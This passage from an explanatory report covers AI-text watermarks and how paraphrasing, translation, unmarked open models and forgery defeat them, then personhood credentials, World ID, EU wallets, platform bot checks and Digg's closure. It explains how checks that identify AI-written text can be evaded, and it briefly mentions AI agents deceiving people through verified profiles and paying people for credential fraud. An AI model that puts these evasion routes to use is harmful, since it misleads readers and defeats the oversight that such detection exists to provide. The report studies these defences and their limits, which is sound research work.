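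Editing weakens the mark further. The 17% in Rijo's title is the detection rate after a quarter of the words had changed. It may come from passages of a different length or subject, so the fall from 80% to 17% only roughly measures the damage. A large drop is plausible, though, because the detector needs the preceding tokens as well as the key to check each token. If the software uses one preceding token and somebody replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the detector can correctly check only 56% of the tokens in the edited text (0.75 × 0.75). If it uses four, that falls to 24% (0.75⁵). Using fewer preceding tokens makes the mark more resistant to editing, but also makes its pattern easier to learn.

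### Paraphrase and translation

Having another model paraphrase a text damages its watermark far more than replacing words with synonyms. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a watermark of its own, tested both kinds of change. After paraphrasing, including by a recent OpenAI model, the researchers could no longer reliably detect any of the watermarking schemes they tested, and the detection rate for their own scheme fell below 10%.

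Other tests in 2026 removed watermarks less completely. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a small open model to paraphrase text that carried a different new watermark. The rewrites kept most of the meaning. The detector still detected the watermark in 35% of the paraphrased texts from one model and 57% from another, and it wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked text paraphrased the same way.

*SAMark* (2026) compared several schemes before and after two kinds of whole-document rewriting. These are scores out of 100 on one of its three detection measures:

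| Scheme | Original text | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | 100 | 78 | 29 |
| SynthID-Text | 99 | 44 | 25 |
| SAMark | 95 | 79 | 77 |

The results for SAMark, a watermarking scheme designed to survive paraphrasing, suggest that companies could use more robust watermarks than they do now. But its designers chose the rewriting methods used to test it, and an attacker who knew the scheme could look for others that remove the watermark.

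*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported the worst result for SynthID-Text, in which paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had first found it. This result is weaker evidence about a well-tuned system, because the detector found the mark in only 20% of the marked texts before any rewriting and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. How much of the mark survives depends on the length of the text, the detection threshold and the paraphrasing model, but inexpensive automated rewriting removed a large part of it in all four studies.

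Translation is at least as effective, since it replaces nearly every word. Both methods require a model that doesn't add its own watermark, because a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark. Ready-made removal tools are less certain to work. Nemecek and colleagues describe one on GitHub that gained more than 10,000 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

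*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues, gives a general reason to expect that better schemes won't end the problem. The paper calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text noticeably worse. It proves that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can check whether a changed text is still as good a response to the original prompt.
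- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long enough series of them can lead from any good response to practically any other.

The attacker makes a small change to the text, keeps it if the text is still good, undoes it if not, and repeats. After enough changes, the text barely depends on the model's original version, so it has no special connection with the key. The detector then flags it no more often than it flags unrelated text, that is, at its false positive rate. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which scheme the company uses.

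Both assumptions are plausible for an opinion on a forum, because there are many good ways to write one and a language model can judge whether a version is good enough. They are less plausible for a mathematical proof, where most small changes would cause a mistake, but such text is also hard to watermark. The result doesn't show that removal is always easy, and the final text may make a different argument from the first one, so an operator who wants to keep particular claims has to check for those as well. The result rules out a watermark that no capable attacker can remove, but a removable one can still help detect AI text when nobody has tried to remove it.

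### Forged marks

Watermarks could be misused to make a genuine campaign look automated. Someone could use a watermarked model to write letters supporting the campaign, send them under invented names and then publicise the detector's results. The watermarks would be real, but the people behind the campaign would have had nothing to do with the letters.

An attacker could also learn the pattern and write marked text without using the company's model. This is easiest if the green list never changes. At the watermark strength in the earlier example, a green word that makes up 1% of ordinary text would make up about 1.3% of marked text. Around 18,000 tokens of output would be enough to distinguish that increase from chance, and the attacker could test many common words at once. If the list changes with the preceding token, the attacker needs about that many examples of what follows each particular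 token, which is much harder to collect.

The criteria in the European Commission's May study of text marking (2026) included how hard a mark is to learn and forge. The risk of forgery is one reason for companies to restrict access to their detectors. Someone with unlimited access could change a few words at a time and check the result until a mark disappeared, or until human text appeared to have one. But the restrictions also stop honest readers from checking a text, and nobody has found a way to give access only to them.

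### Models and files without marks

Text watermarks of this kind depend on the software that draws each token. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, controls that software and can run it without the watermark, so they have no need to remove or forge one. Small models run on ordinary computers, so this takes little money or skill. The EU can require a company to mark the text from its service, but it would have trouble enforcing this against an anonymous operator abroad who runs a downloaded model.

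For images and other files, companies also use metadata, a description attached to the file. C2PA is an open standard for signing this description cryptographically, so that software can detect later changes to it. Claude attaches a C2PA note to supported files to record that it helped make them. OpenAI warns that such metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file, changes its format or takes a screenshot. In its guide to ChatGPT images, OpenAI explains that it also adds an invisible SynthID mark to images because a mark within the picture may survive when the metadata doesn't. Text copied into a comment box has no file metadata, so any mark has to be in the words themselves.

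### What a mark shows about the writer

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's model helped produce the words, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking was the model's. Anthropic says a detected mark "is not fully conclusive" (quoted by CREATe) and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a resident writes a complaint in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the opinion is hers. If she writes in English and asks Claude only to correct her grammar, Claude may change too little for the detector to find the watermark.

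The mark also can't show who controls an account, how many people are behind a group of accounts or who is paying them. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by checking which key fits. They don't claim that Anthropic does this. Such keys could help link one customer's fake accounts, but they could also expose a dissident or whistleblower. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check how companies assign keys.

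A missing mark is even weaker evidence that a person wrote something. The text may be too short or too predictable for the mark to be detected, or somebody may have paraphrased it. It may also come from an older model, an API with the watermark switched off or a model that never had one. Suppose machines wrote 300 of 1,000 comments, 40% of them with models that mark their text. If a detector finds 80% of the marked comments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 895 comments will pass, including about 202 written by machines. Passing therefore lowers the chance that a machine wrote a comment only from 30% to 23%. If an operator uses only unmarked models, nearly all of its comments will pass.

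## How can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

Since operators can use unmarked models, some researchers propose giving people something that software can't get for itself, instead of marking machine text. Their main proposal is the personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. It can stop one operator from opening thousands of accounts on a forum, but a person with one account can still let a chatbot write the posts.

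Adler and colleagues based the idea on two limits of AI as they saw them in 2024: it couldn't pass for a person offline, and it couldn't break modern cryptography. A trusted issuer, such as a tax office, gives out credentials after a check that has some offline component. This needn't be a visit, because a passport is already evidence that its holder once went through the steps to get one. Cryptography then keeps anyone from forging a credential. The proposal has two requirements:

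- **Credential limit:** An issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks at enrolment whether the person already has one, and it makes credentials expire or asks holders to confirm themselves regularly, so that stolen or sold ones stop working.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms:** Each service knows the holder under a different pseudonym. Services can't connect these pseudonyms and the issuer can't trace their use, even if they all pool their records.

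It is easy to limit each person to one account or to protect their anonymity, but harder to do both. Forums could enforce the limit by asking for passport numbers, but anyone who saw two forums' lists could match their members. A certificate showing only that its holder is a person would not reveal who they are, but they could use it to open a thousand accounts.

### One person, two forums

To see how one common design works, suppose Ana wants to join a gardening forum and a local politics forum, and both accept credentials from her country's tax office.

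1. Ana proves her identity to the tax office, which checks that she has no current credential.
2. Her phone picks a long random number *s*, the secret. The office signs it in a sealed form, without seeing it, and the phone stores the secret and the signature.
3. When Ana joins the gardening forum, her phone calculates *N* = *H*(*s*, the forum's name). *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
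4. The phone sends *N* to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof that *N* comes from a secret the tax office has signed.
5. The forum checks the proof with the office's public key, looks for *N* in its list of members and opens an account if *N* is new.

If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same *N* and the forum refuses. She can't invent another number, because that would require another signed secret. If the forum bans her, it keeps *N* on its list, so she can't return with that credential.

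On the political forum, the name in the formula is different, so the number is too. The gardening forum might store 58213 and the political forum 90467, and nothing about the two numbers shows that they belong to one person. The tax office can't work them out either, because it never saw *s*. If it had chosen the secrets itself, it could have calculated every citizen's number on every forum.

A forum can allow each person more than one account. Adler and colleagues mention a site that allows three, with no visible connection between them. Ana's phone could do this by including a 1, 2 or 3 in the formula and proving that it used one of those numbers.

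A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Schnorr's protocol, from 1989, is a simple example. Suppose Ana wants to show that she knows a number *x* for which 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Her *x* is 7, because 2⁷ is 128, or 5 × 23 + 13.

1. She picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The forum sends back a random challenge, say 3.
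3. She calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and subtracts 22, which leaves 3. (2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1, so multiples of 11 in the exponent make no difference.) She sends the 3.
4. The forum checks that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

If Ana didn't know *x*, she could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. The forum learns nothing about *x* from her answer, because the random number she added makes every answer from 0 to 10 equally likely. With numbers this small, the forum could find *x* by trying them all, so real systems use enormous ones. Ana's phone proves in a similar way that it knows a secret signed by the tax office, that the credential hasn't expired, and that *N* comes from this secret and this forum's name.

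### What a valid proof shows

A forum that accepts the proof knows that an issuer it trusts signed the credential, that whoever or whatever is using the phone has the secret, and that nobody has yet used this credential for an account there. If the issuer checked people properly, the forum can't have more verified accounts than there are people with credentials.

The proof only limits how many accounts Ana can hold. It doesn't show the forum whether she wrote her posts herself or whether somebody is paying her for them.

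The limit also rises with the number of issuers. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) gives it as a sum. If issuer *i* allows each person *k*ᵢ identities on a site, one person can have at most *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … identities there. If a forum accepts five issuers and each allows one account per person, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 2,000 people. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit because a single issuer would have too much power. It still restricts an operator far more than a puzzle does.

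Unlinkability also has a narrow meaning, since it covers only the credentials. Ana's two numbers don't reveal that she belongs to both forums, but her internet address, browser, email address or writing style might. Adler and colleagues say that the credentials don't prevent ordinary online tracking.

If Ana loses her phone and the tax office gives her a new credential with a new secret, all her forum numbers change. A banned user could therefore report a lost phone to get a clean start. If the office refuses to replace the credential, Ana can't prove she is a person until the old one expires. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes an older result that communities have to distrust all newcomers unless pseudonyms are free but irreplaceable. Ana could keep her numbers by backing up the secret, but a secret she can copy is also easier to steal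 or sell.

### What the 2026 framework adds

Adler and colleagues described what a credential should do but left most of the cryptography open. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines such requirements precisely enough for proofs. It uses "ideal functionalities", a cryptographic term for descriptions of an imaginary service that is run by a perfectly honest party and does exactly what users want. A real design is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the imaginary service. The definitions cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability, and the paper gives efficient constructions that satisfy them.

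They also add "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to one another as evidence of reputation and real-world contact, while trusted authorities issue personhood credentials. Ana might use relationship credentials to show the gardening forum that three members of local gardening clubs know her, without naming them. This would show that she has some connection with gardening, which a personhood credential can't do. An operator who rented a stranger's personhood credential would then also need relationship credentials from the stranger's friends.

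The proofs can't show that an issuer checks people carefully, since the framework relies on trusted authorities for that. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which describes a demonstration using both types, lists companies, universities and communities among the possible issuers. Each confirms only that the holder is unique among its own people. A forum that accepted all of them would let somebody join three times, as an employee, a graduate and a chess club member.

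### How an issuer recognises someone it has already enrolled

The cryptography works the same way whatever the issuer checks, but the per-person limit is only as reliable as the issuer's ability to detect when someone enrols twice.

| Basis | How the issuer catches a second enrolment | Who has trouble enrolling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government documents | It looks up the tax or document number | People without papers |
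| Iris or face | It compares the scan with everyone enrolled | People far from a scanner or unwilling to use one |
| Meetings in person | Everyone attends at the same time | People who can't attend |
| Vouching | Members vouch only for people they know | Newcomers and people with few contacts |

Governments have an advantage because they already keep the necessary registers. Adler and colleagues mention that British Columbia issues a similar credential. But a government register covers one country, so someone with papers from two countries might get two credentials.

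Using biometrics to check that someone has not already enrolled is much harder than using them to unlock a phone. A phone compares one face with one stored face, while an issuer has to compare each newcomer with everybody enrolled so far. If 18 million people have enrolled and the scanner wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, practically every honest newcomer would match somebody and be turned away. At one false match in a billion comparisons, the issuer would turn away 1.8% of honest newcomers, and at one in a trillion, about 0.002%. Irises therefore suit this task better than faces, because they differ more between people. A liveness check, such as a selfie video, shows only that a living person is at the device at that moment, so the same person can pass it for many accounts.

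People can prove they are human by meeting in person, without documents or scans. "Pseudonym parties" are held at the same hour in different places, and each person who attends gets one token. Nobody can get a second, because nobody can be at two parties at once. Idena, a cryptocurrency project, applied this principle online by giving everyone a test at the same time. This didn't stop people from taking the test for somebody else, as described below.

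Vouching is vulnerable because accepted identities can recommend false ones, as Douceur pointed out. Systems such as SybilGuard try to limit the damage by analysing the whole network of relationships. They assume that honest people are well connected to each other and that few have links to fake accounts. If so, a short random walk, which moves from an honest member to a contact and then to a contact of that contact, will rarely reach the fakes. *Manipulation-resistant reputation* cites a finding that attacks at the edge of the network defeat such methods. Real people at the edge also have few links to the centre, so they look much like a cluster of fakes.

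Vouching systems have also been small. The web of trust behind Ğ1, a cryptocurrency, had 2,590 members in April 2020, according to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). First Person Credentials, a newer project, also relies on personal relationships instead of biometrics, as Biometric Update's *First Person Credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood* explains.

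### World ID

World ID has enrolled far more people than the other proof-of-personhood systems that Adler and colleagues list. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, led its development, originally under the name Worldcoin. A Tools for Humanity employee contributed to the paper by Adler and colleagues, and three coauthors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, though the paper endorses no particular system.

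People enrol by looking into the Orb, a device that photographs their eyes and face and turns the iris pattern into a code. If the code doesn't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID. Their phone can then give a service a zero-knowledge proof with a number specific to that use, much as in Ana's case.

More than 4 million people in 120 countries had registered by March 2024, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024). Porcelli reports that, by World's own count, about 18 million had verified by 2026. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a forum that required a World ID today would exclude almost everyone.

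Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that in October the project also launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents to counter fraud. A bank already knows its customers' names, so anonymity matters less here than it would in a political forum.

Regulators have mostly objected to how World handles biometric data. Kenya suspended World's operations, and in March 2024 Spain's High Court upheld the country's data protection agency's temporary halt. The company accused the agency of circumventing EU law and making inaccurate claims. Some governments later lifted their restrictions, but in October 2025 Colombia's regulator ordered World to permanently stop processing personal data there and to delete the iris templates it held. Nearly two million people in the country had registered,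 according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. The regulator has since made the order final and warned that it binds any foreign firm that processes Colombians' data, as Moss (2026) reports in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*.

Tools for Humanity told the Spanish agency in January 2026 that it planned to reopen in Barcelona the next month with a new design. It had published the Orb's hardware design. Users would keep their biometric data on their own phones, and a technique called anonymised multi-party computation would check that each user was unique without transferring or storing sensitive personal data. The company would also try rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency.

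The agency, the AEPD (2026), responded with a formal warning in February. It said the iris code might still be biometric data, because the company uses it to confirm that a person is unique and hasn't registered before. It also doubted that users fully controlled the data on their phones, since they could reach it only through the company's app. The agency said the company must justify the need for biometrics, which includes considering any less intrusive alternative that works equally well. It did not fine the company or find that it had broken the law, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) points out. But the warning led to a delay in the Spanish relaunch, which MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported three days later.

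Better encryption can reduce the risk, but however well a system splits or disguises the data, it has to keep something derived from each iris to recognise someone who comes back. If it deleted everything at a user's request, that user could enrol again and get a second credential.

### Can European wallets do the job?

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, an app for holding official credentials, by the end of December 2026. Burt (2026), in *Digital identity wallet deadlines collide with expanding use cases*, reported that in September the standards and national versions were still being rushed to meet their deadlines.

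Each wallet holds its owner's person identification data (PID), which must be unique within the member state. According to Porcelli, a European Commission discussion paper accepts that proving possession of a PID would be enough to indicate a human user, provided that a rate limit prevents reuse. That sounds close to a personhood credential, but Porcelli identifies several gaps:

- **Linking:** A wallet can withhold the name and other details, but it still shows the state's signature and the phone's key. Two forums could compare these and recognise the same person. Single-use copies would stop the forums from doing so, but not a forum that works with the state that issued the copies.
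- **Registration:** From 24 December 2026, only registered services may ask a wallet for anything. A bank can manage that more easily than a forum that volunteers run.
- **Counting:** Wallets must create a separate pseudonym for each service. But under the current design, a user can hold several at the same service, or delete one and get another. The wallet's technical framework keeps a limited pseudonym as a requirement for the long run. A person may also have more than one wallet.
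- **Zero-knowledge proofs:** One scheme, Longfellow, can prove in under a second on a phone that the user holds a valid document. The published version reveals at least one fact from the document, and the EU's reference wallet app doesn't enable it.

Porcelli's own design avoids the linking and registration problems by putting one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks the PID once, then uses blind signatures to sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. For each token, the browser chooses two random numbers, *m* and *r*. It hides *m* by multiplying it by *r*ᵉ, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key, and sends the product to the issuer. The issuer signs this product by raising it to its secret power *d*. In the arithmetic these keys use, (*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ × *r*, so the browser divides by *r* to get *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a number the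 issuer never saw. The browser can later use the token at a website, and the issuer won't recognise it.

These tokens can show a website that a person vouches for a visitor, but they don't give the visitor a lasting pseudonym. A forum couldn't recognise Ana when she came back, or keep her out for long if she broke its rules. Porcelli says that comments, edits and votes need a pseudonym for each site, and wallets can't yet give each person a limited number of these. The tokens may soon help websites keep out software that nobody vouches for, but they can't yet limit each person to one account in a discussion.

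### Credentials that change hands

Anyone with access to Ana's secret can prove everything she can. She might lend her phone to a cousin, a thief might take it, or she might rent the credential to a campaign. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them.

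The main warning comes from Idena, where research cited by Porcelli found that accounts had gathered into hidden pools. "Puppeteers" ran most of these pools with other people's keys, and the owners got at most a payment in return. In May 2022, 23 operators controlled roughly 40% or more of all accounts. Idena had only several thousand members at the time and rewarded them in its own currency, so people had an unusually direct reason to rent out their keys. But a campaign could create the same incentive by paying people for their keys. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents advertise paid tasks for people, some involving credential fraud, with a median payment of $25.

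Adler and colleagues reply that credentials should expire or require regular re-authentication. This works well against theft, because the thief can't renew a credential that depends on Ana's passport or face, but less well against renting, because Ana can renew it herself and collect her fee. More frequent checks would make renting harder but would also bother everyone else. Cryptographers have also designed tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make selling risky, but no standard includes them.

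Even without such deterrents, people who rent out their credentials can offer only the few they have. If 1% of a million credential holders did so, campaigns could run 10,000 accounts on a forum that allows one account per credential. That is enough to distort a discussion, but somebody would have to recruit 10,000 people, and any of them might tell a journalist. If the forum didn't require credentials, an operator could create as many accounts with software in an afternoon.

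### A verified person and an agent

Ana can also keep her credential and let a conversational agent post for her. Adler and colleagues concede this, citing someone who hands a verified dating profile to an AI to deceive people, but argue that one such profile does much less damage than hundreds running in parallel. A service that bans delegation could look for signs such as activity at all hours, but it would then be relying on behavioural detection again, which an agent can evade by posting only at ordinary hours.

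Porcelli deliberately allows delegation, as long as the program stays within its owner's quota. One good use would be to let an openly declared agent prove that a person stands behind it. A service could then suspend that person's right to send agents if the agent misbehaved.

In a discussion, limiting each person to one account is better at giving people equal weight than at ensuring they write their own posts. If all 9,500 people on the forum from the earlier examples verified themselves and then let chatbots run their accounts, each person would still have only one account, but chatbots might be writing every post.

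### People who can't get a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. Porcelli's design would exclude anyone without a PID, including people who live outside the EU, and anyone without a personal device that can run a wallet.

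Adler and colleagues want several issuers with different methods, so that somebody without a passport could enrol through a biometric system or through people who know them. They also suggest that such credentials could be easier to get than existing forms of digital identity. But each additional issuer also gives people who already have a credential a chance to get another. A forum can avoid that trade-off by making verification optional, for example by letting unverified newcomers post after a moderator has read their first few comments.

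### Issuers who invent or exclude people

A dishonest issuer could sign credentials for people who don't exist. The forum would find this hard to notice, because a false credential looks the same as Ana's and unlinkability prevents the forum from checking with the issuer whose it is. A government that wanted to run fake accounts, as South Korea's intelligence service did in 2012, could issue itself as many credentials as it needed.

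Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits. Issuers could also publish how many people they have enrolled. A total larger than the population would be a clear sign of fraud, but a few thousand false credentials in a country of millions wouldn't stand out. If a forum discovers the fraud, it can stop accepting that issuer's credentials, but this would also shut out the issuer's honest users unless they had a credential from another issuer.

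The power to exclude is harder to check from outside. In Porcelli's design, a state can stop somebody from getting new tokens by revoking their PID, although the tokens they already hold keep working until the current period ends. Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't remove this power, because the proof has to show that the state hasn't revoked the document. Private issuers can also refuse people, or decide for commercial reasons which services may use their credentials. Having several issuers protects Ana only if the forum accepts more than one that is available to her.

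### When a voluntary check stops being voluntary

Optional verification can make readers less trusting of everyone who goes without it. The same forum has 500 bots among its 10,000 accounts. If 8,000 of the people verify and none of the bots do, bots make up 500 of the 2,000 unverified accounts, or 25%, compared with 5% of all accounts before. Readers now have a reason to trust the 1,500 unverified people less, even though those people have done nothing different. Some of them will verify to escape suspicion, which raises the share of bots among the remaining unverified accounts and gives readers more reason to distrust the people still in that group.

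When some people verify themselves, those who don't can come under suspicion, which pushes them to verify too. Economists call this "unraveling". Adler and colleagues expect it to help with AI agents, since an agent without a credential would look suspicious. They also warn that readers may discount what people write if those people choose not to verify, or even treat it as disinformation.

Adler and colleagues suggest requiring credentials only for additional features and leaving the basic service open to everyone. A platform can abandon such a policy at any time, so a legal limit would protect people better. India's Supreme Court, for example, ruled that banks couldn't make people supply details from Aadhaar, the national identity system, to open an account. Adler and colleagues also point out that institutions overwhelmed by fake accounts might otherwise demand full legal identity, and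 China's authorities had already proposed a national system to link online activity with it. A credential that hides the name is clearly better than that, but this argument applies only where people would otherwise have to identify themselves. An anonymous check would still add a barrier on forums that now require no proof.

### Dissidents

Critics of a hostile government may be unable to get a credential if the government controls the documents or keeps scanning devices out of the country, while its supporters would be verified. Critics who do have a credential may not trust a promise of anonymity that rests on mathematics they can't check, and so may say less. A dishonest website could also ask them to upload an identity card to "renew" the credential, although the system never requires one.

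The service-specific number has its own risk, because it permanently connects Ana to her account. If the police seize her phone, make her unlock it and extract the secret, they can calculate her number for the political forum. If they also have the forum's list of members, they can find her account there, including posts she wrote years ago under a name she has never told anyone. Secure hardware that never releases the secret makes this harder, unless the police can use the unlocked phone to log in. An ordinary anonymous account has no such permanent connection, and Ana can remove most of the evidence on her side by deleting the password and the browser history.

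Adler and colleagues want issuers to store as little as possible and want credentials to withstand governments that force services to hand over records. Limiting what the issuer stores protects Ana against the issuer, but a forum needs its list of numbers to enforce the limit. The forum could ask for a new number every month and delete the old ones, which would reduce what the police could find but also let everyone it had banned come back a month later.

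## What do platforms and laws require of automated accounts?

Reddit and X ask for evidence of a human user only when an account looks automated, and Facebook offers a badge to people who volunteer to be checked. Several governments require some bots to identify themselves, but most of these laws cover sales, elections or commercial chatbots, not most of what people argue about on forums.

### Reddit's name tags

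Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its policy in a post on 25 March (Reddit, 2026). He told readers to assume that any account belongs to a human unless it has an "App" label, which marks automation that Reddit permits. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels moved from individual posts to account profiles on 31 March. Developers can register their bots to get a label, and Reddit also notified accounts that it had itself identified as apps.

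The label applies to a whole account, so it can be wrong about a particular comment. A volunteer moderator who runs a script from her own account might get the label even if she types every comment herself (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use.

Reddit later clarified that AI agents are among the apps that must register and identify themselves. It allows one labelled automated account, but nobody may use scripts or AI to create accounts.

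An operator who wants fake accounts to pass for people won't register them, so Reddit also removes accounts and checks suspicious ones. It was removing accounts long before the new policy, and it removes an average of 100,000 a day, often before anyone sees them. If an account seems automated, Reddit may ask it to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it can't. Huffman said such checks would be rare. He also wanted to treat replies that call someone a bot as reports, although people in the experiments described earlier were poor at telling bots from humans.

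Reddit allows AI-written posts if a person is behind the account, though individual communities can set stricter rules. Its checks therefore test whether a person controls the account. They would have done little to stop the University of Zurich experiment, because a team member could probably have passed the check for all 34 accounts within an hour.

### X and Facebook

X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, objected to people using AI to engage with others "without a human in the loop", according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). In October, X added liveness checks for accounts that its systems suspect. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that owners of these accounts must submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint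 locks. X also planned to let people wave a hand at the camera instead.

Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026) describes a free, voluntary badge for adults who record a short selfie video, which Meta compares with the photos already on their profile. The badge appears in groups, on dating profiles and beside items for sale. Meta warns that the badge doesn't guarantee that someone is trustworthy. PPC Land (2026) notes that the comparison shows that the person matches earlier photos, so it is weaker for a profile with few or recent photos, and that it doesn't establish a legal name. Meta hasn't published failure rates or explained how people can appeal.

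### What a passkey, a fingerprint and a selfie prove

A passkey replaces a password. When someone creates one, their device makes two linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives the website the public one. To verify the user, the website sends the device a random number. The device asks the user to unlock it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, then uses the private number to sign the random one. The website checks the signature with the public number.

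A passkey check shows that something holding the private number responded and that the device reported being unlocked. Huffman described this as evidence that "a human probably did something". But a human may have done nothing, because a passkey can be stored in software, and developers' testing tools include simulated devices that approve requests without anyone touching them. A website can request evidence of the device's type, but passkeys copied between a person's devices often don't provide it.

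Face ID and Touch ID compare the user's face or fingerprint with one stored on the phone, and the phone reports only whether they match. This protects the user's privacy, but X can't tell whether the same finger approved fifty other accounts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit, too, started with Face ID and passkeys.

The platform can examine the face itself in a selfie video. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, describes the aim of liveness detection as deciding whether a sample comes from a living person at the sensor rather than from, for example, a photograph. An attacker can hold a screen up to the camera or use software to replace the camera's picture with a generated video.

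| Check | What the platform learns | What it can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passkey | Something with the right key answered and reported an unlocked device | Software answering alone, or one person answering for many accounts |
| Face ID or Touch ID | A phone recognised a face or finger stored on it | One person approving many accounts |
| Selfie video | A living person seems to be at the camera | A convincing fake, or one person recording many videos |
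| Hand wave | Somebody seems to be moving a hand at the camera | A convincing fake, or the same hand for many accounts |

A platform could compare the face in each new selfie video with all the others to catch people who open duplicate accounts, but it would face the same storage and false-match problems as an issuer that scans irises. If it checked only suspicious accounts, it would also miss duplicates it didn't suspect.

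None of the checks shows who writes the posts because, as with a CAPTCHA, a person can pass and then hand the account back to an agent. They do make large operations more work to run. If X had sent a one-minute check to each of the 42,000 accounts it removed, passing them all would have taken 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work for one person. An operator with 20 accounts would have needed 20 minutes.

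### Checking everyone or only suspects

In this example, the forum has 500 bots among its 10,000 accounts, and the detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people. Of the people asked to verify, 10% refuse or fail, and operators get 20% of their bots through the check. These rates are invented, since neither Reddit nor X appears to have published its own.

| | Only flagged accounts | Every account |
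| --- | --- | --- |
| People asked to verify | 475 | 9,500 |
| People shut out | About 48 | 950 |
| Bots shut out | 360 | 400 |
| Bots remaining | 140 | 100 |

Checking everyone shuts out 40 more bots and about 900 more people, which is hard to justify for most discussions. Universal checks make more sense where a few dozen bots could do serious damage, or where nearly everyone can pass the check easily.

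The two policies also harm different people. Universal checks exclude people without a suitable device and those who won't show their face to a company. Checks on suspected bots mostly affect people who look like bots to the software, who may include those who post at odd hours or write in a formal style like a chatbot's. A mistaken flag can be hard to undo. PPC Land describes a Reddit user who lost an Instagram account after being wrongly flagged and couldn't get it back by sending videos of herself.

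If user reports help trigger checks on suspected accounts, a group can harass an opponent by reporting them repeatedly until Reddit asks for proof that they are human. Huffman's post described no specific protection against this. A platform could reduce the harm by letting the account keep posting while the check is pending, and by ignoring further reports for some months after the owner passes it.

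### What happened to Digg

Digg, a site where members post links and vote on them, reopened to the public in January 2026. Its founder, Kevin Rose, had said he didn't want to "force everyone down some kind of crazy KYC process" (quoted by Slashdot), referring to the "know your customer" identity checks that banks carry out. Digg planned to combine several weaker signs of trust instead, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

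Digg closed on 13 March. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that within hours of the launch, spammers had noticed that links on Digg could still raise a website's position in Google's results. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but "none of it was enough", he wrote, and Digg could no longer trust its votes and comments.

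Mezzell's second reason, given in the same letter, was that Digg had struggled to find a product that enough people wanted and had underestimated how attached people were to the communities they already used. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reported both causes, but a post from Digg's official account, quoted by Daily Dot, mentioned only the lack of product-market fit. A company has some reason to blame bots rather than admit that too few people came, and Digg gave no figures for what share of its accounts or votes were automated.

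The two explanations are compatible, because a shortage of people makes bots a bigger problem. If 20,000 bots join a site with 50,000 human members, they make up 29% of accounts. On a site with 5 million people, the same bots would make up 0.4%. New forums may therefore need stronger checks than established ones, even though turning people away hurts them more. Digg came back in May as an aggregator of AI news, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

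### What the platforms stand to gain

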